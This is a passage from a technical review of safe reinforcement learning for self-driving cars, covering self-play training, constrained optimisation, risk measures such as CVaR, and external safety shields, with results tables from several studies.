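In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar method for a car that they eventually want to drive itself in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode placed 32 vehicles in a 200-metre square, along with stationary cars and pedestrians who followed fixed paths. As in Gigaflow, every driver had random reward weights.

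Vehicles also differed in tyre grip and in how strongly they responded to steering and acceleration, and the policy could not observe these differences. Policies trained without the varied responses to steering and acceleration made no meaningful progress in CARLA, whose cars respond less directly to the controls.

The researchers trained two networks for 8 to 10 days each on one graphics processor. Deep Sets summarises all nearby objects of one kind by keeping the highest value of each feature. The Transformer relates every object to every other, which is slower, so it trained on only 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 630 for Deep Sets. Both had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's networks. The results below come from CARLA. The infraction and collision rates have no stated unit, so they only allow comparison between columns.

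| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in training | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| Driving score, Leaderboard routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Route completion, Leaderboard routes | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Red-light violations, Leaderboard routes | 1.18 | 2.20 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violations, Leaderboard routes | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Collisions with vehicles, Leaderboard routes | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
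| Collisions with vehicles, LAV | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Collisions with vehicles, Longest6 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The Transformer has a very low driving score, mostly because it runs red lights and stop signs and leaves routes unfinished. CARLA's driving score penalizes running a red light nearly as much as hitting a vehicle. The Transformer's collision rates with vehicles and pedestrians are broadly similar to Gigaflow's.

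Deep Sets trained on 11 times as much driving as the Transformer but hit other vehicles more often on all three benchmarks, so the design of the network mattered more here than the amount of driving. Gigaflow's policy scored better, but it had at least 15 times as much driving, a larger network and training on variants of CARLA's own maps, and any of these could explain the difference.

### A gap beside the stop line

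Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. In about 84% of them, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red. The training reward penalises a car only for touching the line during red, whereas CARLA also counts a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. Most of the recorded violations therefore did not break the training rule, and the high violation rate greatly overstates how often the Transformer drove into a junction against a red light.

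The other 16% were real failures. In the Tartu simulator, the stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction. The car pulled into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and ran the red light without a penalty.

The reward also penalizes driving against the lane direction, but only lightly. At the weights used for testing, the penalty for two seconds in the oncoming lane is about 0.5 points, compared with 1 point for crossing the red line. For at least half of the drivers in training, the penalty for the same detour was no more than 0.05 points, so the policy had plenty of opportunity to learn it. More training under this reward would give the policy no reason to stop taking the detour. The researchers propose a further penalty for driving through the junction itself while the light is red. They also note that Gigaflow had very few red-light violations under what they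 believe was a similar reward, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

The stop-sign violations have a different cause. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the researchers gave no penalty for failing to stop. Of the 117 violations they watched, 62% occurred when there was no other vehicle to yield to. In 24%, the car did yield but stopped before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

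### Safe among copies, by the wrong rule

In one test, Sisask and colleagues put one copy of the Transformer on a main road and another on a side road with a yield line. They set up 63 encounters in which the cars would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, contrary to the traffic rule. Hiding the yield lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter.

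The copies therefore avoided each other in a way that barely depended on the road markings. This works as long as both drivers do it. A human on the side road would normally wait, and one on the main road would expect to go first. A collision rate measured among copies does not reflect this mismatch with human drivers.

The car also behaved inconsistently towards pedestrians. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped in 14% of scenes, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut across in front in 15%.

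Other drivers' caution mattered too. Late in the Transformer's training, 49% of collisions involved a vehicle whose collision weight was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If weights are spread evenly, about 19% of pairs include such a vehicle. The other driver's weight made little difference, so a careful driver could not make up for a reckless one. In Gigaflow's self-play test, every driver had the maximum weight.

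The Transformer's 15 collisions with vehicles in CARLA are consistent with this. Five were side-swipes, three happened while it was overtaking in the oncoming lane, and two followed a failure to yield at a four-way stop. In the other five, another vehicle hit the car or the two already overlapped at the start. The Transformer's collision results match Gigaflow's only in CARLA. On Waymax, it collided or left the road in about 3.7% of scenes, against 0.8% for Gigaflow.

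### Thirty minutes of human driving

If the trouble is that copies develop their own conventions, recordings of people might steer training towards human ones. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tested how much human driving that takes. They first trained a network $\tau$ to imitate recorded drivers, then trained a new policy $\pi$ in self-play with an added penalty for differing from it:

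$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|o)\big)\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.075$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ grows when the policy gives a low probability to an action that the imitator gives a high probability. The program computes it for the observations $o$ that the policy actually encounters. If the imitator almost always waits at a junction, the term penalizes a policy for rushing ahead, even if no crash follows.

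The rest of the reward was 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Each policy trained on 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. In the test, the policy controlled one car in each of 10,000 new scenes, while all other road users followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as at-fault if the other vehicle was in front of the policy's car and the car was moving towards it.

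| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Half an hour of recordings reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds. But the cars left the road more than twice as often, and the share of fully successful drives hardly changed.

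The larger gain was in severity. Without human data, 23.3% of 213 at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With human data, 2.0% of 62 did, so the number of severe crashes fell from about 50 to about one.

Slower driving may explain much of this. The policy without human data finished its drives in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the policy with human data. Discounting rewards a car for arriving as early as possible, and people rarely drive that way. A simple speed penalty might have had some of the same effect, but the experiment did not include one. Resembling human drivers is also not enough to avoid collisions with them. SMART, an imitation system trained on 52 days of recordings, matched human driving most closely on a standard realism score but had an at-fault collision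 rate of 1.6%.

The researchers also varied the number of recorded scenes used in self-play and tested the policies on 200 scenes with especially many crossing paths. These are the at-fault collision rates with recorded road users:

| Scenes used in self-play | No human driving | 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
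| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Adding more varied scenes helped a great deal up to 10,000, but going from 10,000 to 50,000 brought no further improvement in either column. The human data lowered the level at which the rate flattened, which suggests that a lack of varied scenes was not the only problem. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the short recordings contain too few difficult encounters, so longer or more crowded scenes might still help.

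The advantage of using human data shrank when rule-based drivers that can brake replaced the recorded ones. With 50,000 scenes, the at-fault rate was 3.8% without human data and 2.8% with 30 minutes of it.

An earlier method, *SPACeR* (2025), also anchors self-play to a model of human driving, but that model learned from all 500,000 scenes in Waymo's training set. SPACeR's training also replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists, so Cornelisse and colleagues argue that its results cannot separate the effect of the anchor from that of the recordings. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that a related method, which adds an imitation loss to self-play, keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour and limits what self-play can discover. This limit matters most in emergencies, which half an hour of ordinary driving is unlikely to contain.

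Recorded road users also represent people imperfectly because they never react. They will drive into a car that has stopped in their path, and they never take advantage of one that hesitates. When the researchers trained policies directly against the recordings, the at-fault rate among recorded road users was 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than with any amount of human data in self-play. When the same policies drove among copies of themselves, the rate was 0.8% to 1.2%.

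## Constraints and risk measures in place of a single reward

Even with vast amounts of simulated driving, the designer has to choose a collision penalty. If the penalty is too small, the policy gets more reward by crashing than by avoiding crashes. If it is too large, a policy that can't yet drive well learns to keep the car parked. With constrained methods, the designer instead sets a limit on collisions, and the training program searches for a penalty that enforces it.

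A constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, adds a cost $c$ and a limit $d$ to the usual decision problem:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,c_t\right] \le d$$

$J_R$ is the average return. If $c$ is 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise, and later costs are not discounted, $J_C$ is the average number of collisions per trip. If costs are discounted with $\gamma_c = 0.99$ at ten steps per second, a collision 30 seconds into a trip adds only 0.05 to $J_C$, so a limit of 0.01 on $J_C$ would allow such a collision on one trip in five.

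### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method turns the two goals into one by giving cost a weight $\lambda$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Each round of training has four steps.

1. The car drives with the current policy, and the program records rewards and costs separately.
2. The program updates one critic for return and another for cost.
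3. It moves the actor towards actions with a high value of $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$.
4. It compares the measured cost with the limit and changes the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The weight rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls when cost is below it. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast.

The brisk policy A crashes on 1% of its trips, and the careful policy B never crashes. With the crash penalty removed from the reward, A has a return of 99 and a cost of 0.01, while B has a return of 97.9 and a cost of zero. If the limit is 0.005 and $\eta$ is 1,000, $\lambda$ rises by 5 per update while the learner drives like A. Once $\lambda$ passes 110, B scores higher and the learner switches. The cost is then zero, so $\lambda$ falls by 5 per update until A scores higher again.

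The learner spends about half its updates on each policy. Its average crash rate is 0.005, exactly the limit, but A crashes at twice the permitted rate and B is slower than it needs to be. The best solution within the limit is to choose between A and B by coin toss before each trip, which earns an average reward of 98.45. A team that saves only the last policy gets either A or B. Real networks can also learn driving styles between the two, so training can settle, though it often doesn't.

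### Why cost swings around the limit

A neural network needs many updates to respond to a change in the weight $\lambda$. Meanwhile, $\lambda$ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit $d$, so it peaks just as the cost returns to $d$. The excess weight then pushes the cost well below $d$, and the car drives too cautiously. The weight has to fall a long way before the car drives normally again, and by then it may have fallen too far.

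Rare collisions make this worse. If a policy crashes on 1% of its trips, 37% of batches of 100 trips contain no crash, and the weight falls after each of those batches even though the policy has not improved.

PID control, which engineers also use in cruise control, dampens the swings. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, set the weight to

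$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_p\,\tilde e_t + I_t + K_d\,D_t\big)$$

Here $\tilde e_t$ is the smoothed excess of cost over the limit, $I_t$ accumulates past excess just as the plain $\lambda$ does, and $D_t$ is the recent rise in cost, or zero if cost is falling. Suppose the limit is 0.01, the cost has just risen from 0.02 to 0.03, and $I_t$ is 50. With $K_p = 1{,}000$ and $K_d = 2{,}000$, and ignoring the smoothing, the weight is 20 + 50 + 20 = 90. When the cost falls back to the limit, the first and last terms are zero, so the weight drops immediately to $I_t$. The plain method would have to reduce all of the excess weight gradually, update by update.

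Jiang and colleagues trained SAC on an emergency manoeuvre with both the plain update and the PID update. With the plain update, reward fell sharply early in training and varied more between runs, but it eventually reached a comparable level. So in their experiment, PID control mainly made training steadier.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, has no slowly changing weight. At each update it looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that are close to the current policy and stay within the limit according to a local estimate:

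$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

$A_C$ is the extra cost of an action compared with the current policy's usual behaviour, and $\delta$ limits how far the policy may move. If the current policy is so far over the cost limit that no step within $\delta$ satisfies the first condition, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce cost.

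Wen, Duan and colleagues adapted the method to vehicles in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020). They added a third network to estimate risk and ran several synchronised learners in different parts of the state space, so that each update would use more varied experience. They tested their version on two simulated driving tasks.

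CPO comes with a bound on how far one update can overshoot:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in expected cost that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the fraction equals about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. Even if $\epsilon_C$ is only 0.001, the guarantee permits 1.4 collisions per trip above the limit, which makes the guarantee useless when the limit is 0.01.

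### What the guarantees cover

The Lagrangian method has a firmer guarantee in small problems. If there are finitely many states and actions, all values are exact, and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit, then for some weight $\lambda^*$ the maximum of $L$ equals the best return within the limit. With suitably small steps, alternating updates approach this solution on average over the run, but the last policy may still exceed the limit, as A and B showed.

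A neural network driving in city traffic meets almost none of these conditions. Cost critics also tend to underestimate cost, so a policy can end up above its cost limit, as COX-Q's did.

But suppose training works perfectly and the limit of 0.01 collisions per trip holds. A policy that crashes every time it meets a certain type of junction still satisfies it, provided that junction comes up on only 1% of trips:

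$$J_C = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.01$$

The policy has converged, the constraint holds, and anyone whose route includes that junction will crash.

### The worst share of outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst outcomes. For a return $Z$ and a share $\beta$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Z \mid Z \le \text{VaR}_\beta(Z)\,\big]$$

where $\text{VaR}_\beta$, the value at risk, is the return that marks off the worst share $\beta$. If many trips have exactly that return, the average includes only enough of them to make up the share.

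Under the original reward of 100 for a completed trip and −100 for a crash, policy A earns 100 on 99 of 100 trips and −100 on the other. Its worst 25 trips average (24 × 100 − 100)/25 = 92, its worst five average 60, and its worst one is −100. If B earns 97.9 on every trip, its CVaR is 97.9 at every level. A has the higher average return, at 98, but B does clearly better on the worst quarter of trips.

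This does not solve the problem of rare crashes, though. For a policy that drives like A and crashes on a share $p$ of its trips, with $p$ no larger than $\beta$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = 100 - \frac{200\,p}{\beta}$$

The average return is $100 - 200p$, so averaging over only the worst quarter of trips makes each crash count four times as much. A brisk policy that crashes on one trip in 400 still scores higher than B.

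CVaR over whole trips can't detect the junction fault either. The table compares a policy with this fault to one that has a 1% chance of crashing on any trip, whatever the route. When CVaR is applied to cost, the worst trips are those with the most collisions.

| Expected collisions | Always crashes at one junction type | 1% risk on every trip |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all trips | 0.01 | 0.01 |
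| Average over the worst 5% of trips | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average over the worst 1% of trips | 1 | 1 |
| On the approach to that junction type | 1 | at most 0.01 |

Only the last row distinguishes them. To catch this fault, a method has to limit the expected cost in each state, so that safe driving elsewhere can't offset a high cost in one state. The critics in the CVaR experiments below estimate the worst outcomes state by state, but a network trained on few examples of the junction may still get those estimates wrong.

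### Cars that avoid crashes by not merging

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained a car to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a highway. Their critic predicts the mean and variance of the return, which they assume is normally distributed so that they can compute CVaR from a formula. The actor receives the share $\alpha$ (the $\beta$ above) as an input, so a single network can drive cautiously or boldly.

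A bell curve describes rare crashes poorly. Policy A's return has a mean of 98 and a standard deviation of 19.9. A bell curve with those values puts the average of the worst 1% of trips at about 45, when the true figure is −100. The published formula also subtracts the wrong number of standard deviations from the mean. It uses $\phi(\alpha)/\Phi(\alpha)$, which is 0.79 at $\alpha = 0.02$, while the correct number for a bell curve is 2.42. This may be a slip in notation, but if the program used the same formula, the labels understate how much of the distribution each setting takes into account.

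In the left turn, the policy with $\alpha$ at 0.1 or below completed every test without a collision, even when the other traffic was faster and denser than in training. PPO crashed in 15% to 49% of those tests. The results for the merge were very different. The table shows the range over six settings with faster or denser traffic, with 100 trials in each.

| Policy | Collisions | Completed merges |
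|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.02$ | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| $\alpha = 0.3$ | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| $\alpha = 0.6$ | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| $\alpha = 1.0$ | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 1–5% | 95–99% |

Tang and colleagues write that success stayed high, but the most cautious policies hardly ever merged. The reward explains why this can happen. A collision scores −50, not completing the merge scores 0, and a merge that takes 100 steps scores about 16.8. At $\alpha = 0.02$, trying to merge beats staying put only if the chance of a crash is below

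$$0.02 \times \frac{16.8}{16.8 + 50} \approx 0.5\%$$

A cautious critic will rarely predict a risk that low in denser traffic than it trained on. DDPG, which maximises average return, completed more merges than any of the CVaR settings and had only a few more collisions than CVaR with $\alpha = 0.6$.

### The worst quarter at intersections

A newer system gives up less progress. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, trained five critics, each to predict 32 points of the return distribution, and an actor to maximise the average of the distribution's worst quarter. The full system also has a filter that corrects actions at run time. The tests used simulated intersections without traffic lights. A violation is a collision or a breach of a traffic rule, and a car times out if it makes too little progress.

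| Method | Violations | Timed out | Success | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.1% | 3.5% | 75.4% | 8.5 |
| SAC with an ensemble of critics | 15.2% | 5.9% | 78.9% | 7.9 |
| Lagrangian, one weight | 12.4% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.6 |
| Lagrangian, a weight for each state | 13.6% | 22.1% | 64.4% | 6.6 |
| Worst quarter, no filter | 10.1% | 0.1% | 89.4% | 7.8 |
| Worst quarter with filter | 4.5% | 3.2% | 92.3% | 7.3 |

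The comparison between the ensemble and the worst-quarter policy without the filter comes closest to isolating the effect of the risk measure. Violations fall by a third with almost no loss of speed. Adding the filter removes more than half of the remaining violations, and the complete system is 14% slower than SAC. In denser traffic, violations rise to 7.9% with the filter and 15.5% without it, compared with 35.3% for SAC.

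Here the Lagrangian with a weight for each state had slightly more violations than the one with a single weight, and many more timeouts, although in principle it should catch faults like the one at the junction. A network has to learn the weight for every state, which is harder than adjusting one number. The results also varied a lot between runs, so the difference in violations may be due to chance.

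Li and colleagues also tried other shares. With a very small share, the critics rated ordinary situations as dangerous and the car froze, much as in the merging experiment.

### Limits on every state

Reachability analysis determines whether a car can still stay safe from its current state. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, roughly that of packed snow, a car at 15 metres per second needs about 38 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 25 metres ahead, the car can't brake in time. Unless it can steer around the obstacle, it is already in an unsafe state, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

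Jiang and colleagues define a number $h$ that is positive when the car overlaps an obstacle or loses stability. The reachability value is the worst $h$ on the way ahead if the car drives as well as possible:

$$V(x) = \min_\pi\ \max_{0\le t\le T}\ h(x_t)$$

If $V(x) \le 0$, some way of driving keeps the car safe for the whole period. The full definition also assumes the worst possible disturbances, such as patches of lower grip. A policy that never left the states with $V \le 0$ would not crash during that period, even in rare situations.

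Computing $V$ exactly is impractical for a realistic car, so Jiang and colleagues estimated it from more than 300 avoidance runs by five professional drivers. After they enlarged the data set, about 35% of the runs were collisions. They prove that repeated exact updates converge to a single value function, but the proof doesn't cover a neural network fitted to recordings. The training target also uses the recorded next state instead of the worst possible one.

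Training then uses the estimate as a cost between 0 and 1 whenever $V$ is positive, and limits the discounted sum of these costs to 1.0. This limit allows a step at full cost on every drive. Training therefore again limits only an average, even though the definition covers every state.

The simulated test had one stationary obstacle on a slippery road. All three versions of the method avoided it with all ten random seeds. If each seed stands for one test drive, ten drives without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of up to 26%. The car returned to its lane and reached the target in 100% of runs with the full method, 90% (one run fewer) with the plain weight update, and 70% when the cost depended only on the present $h$.

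In a real car at about 15 metres per second, the learned policy also avoided the obstacle, as did a planner that computes a path and follows it. The policy's peak sideways speed was 0.67 metres per second, compared with the planner's 1.24. A separate controller held the forward speed in training, so the experiment can't show whether the policy would have traded speed for safety.

### Safety critics that look ahead

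Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, limited expected cost for individual actions. Their cost starts before a collision, when the predicted paths of the car and another vehicle overlap. Two safety critics estimate the future cost, and the actor's objective includes the penalty

$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ Q_C(s,a) - 0.05\big)$$

Only the excess counts, so a very safe moment can't offset a dangerous one. Because the excess is never negative, the published update can raise $\lambda$ but never lower it.

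The policies made left turns, right turns and straight crossings at intersections without traffic lights. Collisions in the table include cases where the vehicle left the road. "Attention" is a network design that gives more weight to the vehicles that matter most for the next move.

| Method | Collisions | Timed out | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.9% | 0.1% | 10.7 |
| PPO with fixed safety penalty | 20.9% | 0.3% | 9.9 |
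| SAC with fixed safety penalty | 13.7% | 1.4% | 9.6 |
| SAC with Lagrangian weight | 12.6% | 1.7% | 9.3 |
| Safety critics without attention | 7.6% | 1.7% | 8.9 |
| Attention without safety critics | 4.3% | 0.0% | 8.5 |
| Both | 1.6% | 0.5% | 8.4 |

Attention alone prevented more collisions than the safety critics alone, so many of the crashes probably happened because the network misinterpreted the traffic, which no constraint can correct directly. The full method drove 12% slower than SAC with a fixed penalty, but the reward's target speed was 9 metres per second, and all the methods with collision rates above 10% exceeded it. The safety critics also correct actions at run time, like the filter in the worst-quarter system, so the 1.6% collision rate is for the policy and critics together.

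CPO may have performed poorly because it needed more training, rather than because it uses constraints. Every method trained for the same 10,000 drives, and the two that learn only from data collected by the current policy, CPO and PPO, had the most collisions.

### Predicting the time to the next violation

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) kept the constraint unchanged and added a safety prediction to the policy's observation. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until the next collision or departure from the road, up to 60 steps ahead.

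They added the prediction to five constrained methods and tested each on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings and 1,000 from nuPlan. Colliding and being off the road each carry a penalty of 2 points per step. Each cell shows the result without the prediction, then with it.

| Method | Waymo cost | Waymo success | nuPlan cost | nuPlan success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
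| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO with PID weight | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

Only P3O, which penalises cost above the limit, improved on both measures in both data sets. The prediction more than doubled the cost on nuPlan for TRPO, which, like CPO, keeps each update small. Replays of the recorded human drivers had costs of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on nuPlan, far lower than those of any of the policies.

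Keswani and Bhattacharyya don't list collisions separately. With the prediction, P3O still left the road in 9% of Waymo scenes and 8% of nuPlan scenes. Its average route completion hardly changed on Waymo but fell from 86% to 72% on nuPlan, which is hard to reconcile with its higher success rate there. Many of the cost and success differences are statistically significant, but the test compares policies scene by scene, so it can't show that the same method would do better after another training run.

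The prediction helped more clearly when the researchers added noise to the distance sensor. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise levels, but it stayed below 3 with the prediction.

### Whether a fixed penalty would do as well

In theory, a fixed penalty of $\lambda^*$ gives the same best score as the constraint, so a designer could train with several penalties and keep the policy with an acceptable collision rate. The results from Leng and colleagues fit this view. SAC's collision rate was 13.7% with a fixed penalty and 12.6% with a Lagrangian weight, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs.

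The gap was larger in the experiments by Li and colleagues, 21.1% against 12.4%, and SAC's reward already included a fixed 50-point penalty for collisions. But timeouts rose by about as much as violations fell, so the success rate stayed the same. A heavier fixed penalty might also have reduced violations while increasing timeouts.

The same objection applies to CVaR. In the merging task, as long as crashes are rarer than 2%, maximising the average of the worst 2% of outcomes is equivalent to maximising the average of all outcomes with a collision penalty of about 3,300 points. Tang and colleagues had first tried a fixed penalty of 1,000 but abandoned it because the car often didn't attempt to merge. The same happened under their most cautious setting.

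However, nobody knows $\lambda^*$ in advance, and it changes with the traffic and the scale of the reward. An adjustable weight can also recover from a mistake. If it grows so large that the car stays parked, the cost drops to zero and the weight falls until driving is again worth more than staying parked, whereas a fixed penalty that large keeps the car parked. This recovery depends on how the weight is updated, and the update rule that Leng and colleagues published does not provide it. A limit also makes the accepted collision rate explicit, while Knox and colleagues had to work it out from each reward function.

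There are also limits that no fixed penalty can meet exactly. Meeting a limit between the crash rates of A and B, for example, requires a mixture of the two. It is unclear how often this matters in driving. Both intersection studies compared the Lagrangian weight with a single fixed penalty, so they don't show how close a well-chosen fixed penalty would come.

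## Safety checks outside the learned policy

Cost limits and risk measures shape a policy during training, but the trained network can still output any action, including one that causes a crash. A separate component can check each action before the car carries it out. In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed using a fixed program of this kind for safety and learning only comfort and tactics, because a collision penalty large enough to prevent rare accidents makes the return too variable to learn from.

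### Learned goals and a planner with fixed limits

The system consists of two functions, one applied to the output of the other:

$$\pi_\theta = \pi^{(T)} \circ \pi_\theta^{(D)}$$

The learned function $\pi_\theta^{(D)}$ takes a description of the traffic and outputs goals, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call Desires. The goals are a target speed, a position across the road (the centre of a lane or the line between two lanes), and a label for every other vehicle meaning "give way to it", "go ahead of it" or "keep clear of its path".

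The planner $\pi^{(T)}$ does not learn. It searches for a path over the next second, described by ten positions 0.1 seconds apart, and charges each path a cost for missing the goals. Suppose the car would reach the point where its path crosses another vehicle's at step $i$, and the other vehicle would get there at step $j$. Giving way means arriving at least half a second later, so the cost is

$$\big[\,0.1\,(j-i) + 0.5\,\big]_+$$

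where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If the car arrives after 0.6 seconds and the other vehicle after 0.4, the cost is 0.3. If the car arrives after a full second, the cost is zero.

The planner can trade these costs against each other, but it rejects any path that leaves the roadway or comes too close to where another vehicle is predicted to be at about the same time. If the learned goal is to pull in ahead of a lorry and every path that does so comes too close, the planner chooses a path that misses the goal.

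The split also makes learning easier. The network makes a series of small decisions: whether to change lanes, whether to go now or edge towards the lane marking, whether to speed up, and how to label each vehicle. After it decides to change lanes, two or three seconds of driving are enough to evaluate the labels, while the whole merge lasts about 25 seconds.

The published limits don't support the claim by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that this design can "always ensure functional safety". A car at 16 metres per second, the speed in their merging example, needs two seconds to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s². A path can therefore be clear for one second and still lead to a crash that braking can't prevent. The planner also relies on a single predicted path for each vehicle, which other drivers may not follow.

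### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which the same researchers published in 2017, replaces the single prediction with limits on how badly other drivers may behave. Its rules are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For one car following another, they use the same safe-gap formula as Abouelazm and colleagues' risk penalty. As a safety rule, the formula requires the rear car to brake whenever the gap is too small, whatever action the policy has chosen.

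Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The following car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 1 second and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The required gap is the following car's stopping distance minus the leader's:

$$\left(20 + 1 + \frac{22^2}{2\times 4}\right) - \frac{20^2}{2\times 8} = 56.5 \text{ metres}$$

If the designer assumes that the following car will brake as hard as the leader, the required following distance drops to about 26 metres. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of such assumptions.

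### Choosing among permitted actions

A shield blocks or replaces a policy's unsafe actions, which it can identify using a probability instead of a distance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) built a shield for a left turn at an intersection without traffic lights. The policy had four actions: brake hard, brake moderately, hold speed and accelerate.

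Before training, they computed $P^{\max}(s,a)$ for every state and action. This is the probability of completing the turn without a collision if the car takes action $a$ and then drives as safely as possible. The shield permits the actions

$$\text{Act}(s) = \{\,a : P^{\max}(s,a) > 0.9999\,\}$$

If no action qualifies, the car follows the safest policy available.

The computation needs a finite number of states, so the researchers rounded positions to 2 metres and vehicle speeds to 2 metres per second. Even then, a scene with the car, another vehicle and a pedestrian has about 23 million combinations. To avoid handling all of these together, they computed the car's permitted actions separately for the other vehicle and for the pedestrian, and allowed only actions in both sets. If the sets had no action in common, the car braked hard.

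They then trained DQN with and without the shield for a million steps. The table shows the share of 10,000 simulations that had a collision, and then the average number of time steps needed to complete the turn.

| Driver | Pedestrian only | Other car only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of permitted actions | 0%, 77 steps | 0%, 76 steps | 0%, 87 steps |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 42 steps | 2.18%, 27 steps | 3.62%, 42 steps |
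| DQN without shield | 0.63%, 23 steps | 0.20%, 15 steps | 0.96%, 22 steps |
| DQN with shield | 0%, 17 steps | 0%, 22 steps | 0%, 28 steps |

With the shield, choosing actions at random was as safe as following the learned policy, so the shield was enough to prevent collisions without any learning. Learning made the shielded car about three times as fast in the scene with a pedestrian and another car. The unshielded learner was even faster in the two scenes with another car, but it crashed. In the scene with only a pedestrian, the shielded learner was safer and faster than the unshielded one.

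Tuning the reward did not produce a policy as good as the one with a safety check. Bouton and colleagues trained the car without the check, giving it 1 point for completing the turn and varying the collision penalty from 1 to 5 points. At 5 points, the car stayed at its starting position.

Ten thousand simulations without a collision are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. The claimed guarantee, a success probability of at least 0.9999, may not hold over a whole turn. The threshold applies to each action separately and assumes that the car drives as safely as possible afterwards, but the learner may take another small risk at the next step. If it took a risk of just under 1 in 10,000 at each of 28 steps, it would crash on nearly 0.3% of its turns. The simulations suggest that risks did not add up this way at the test intersection, since even random choices caused no collisions.

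### A supervisor that predicts lane changes

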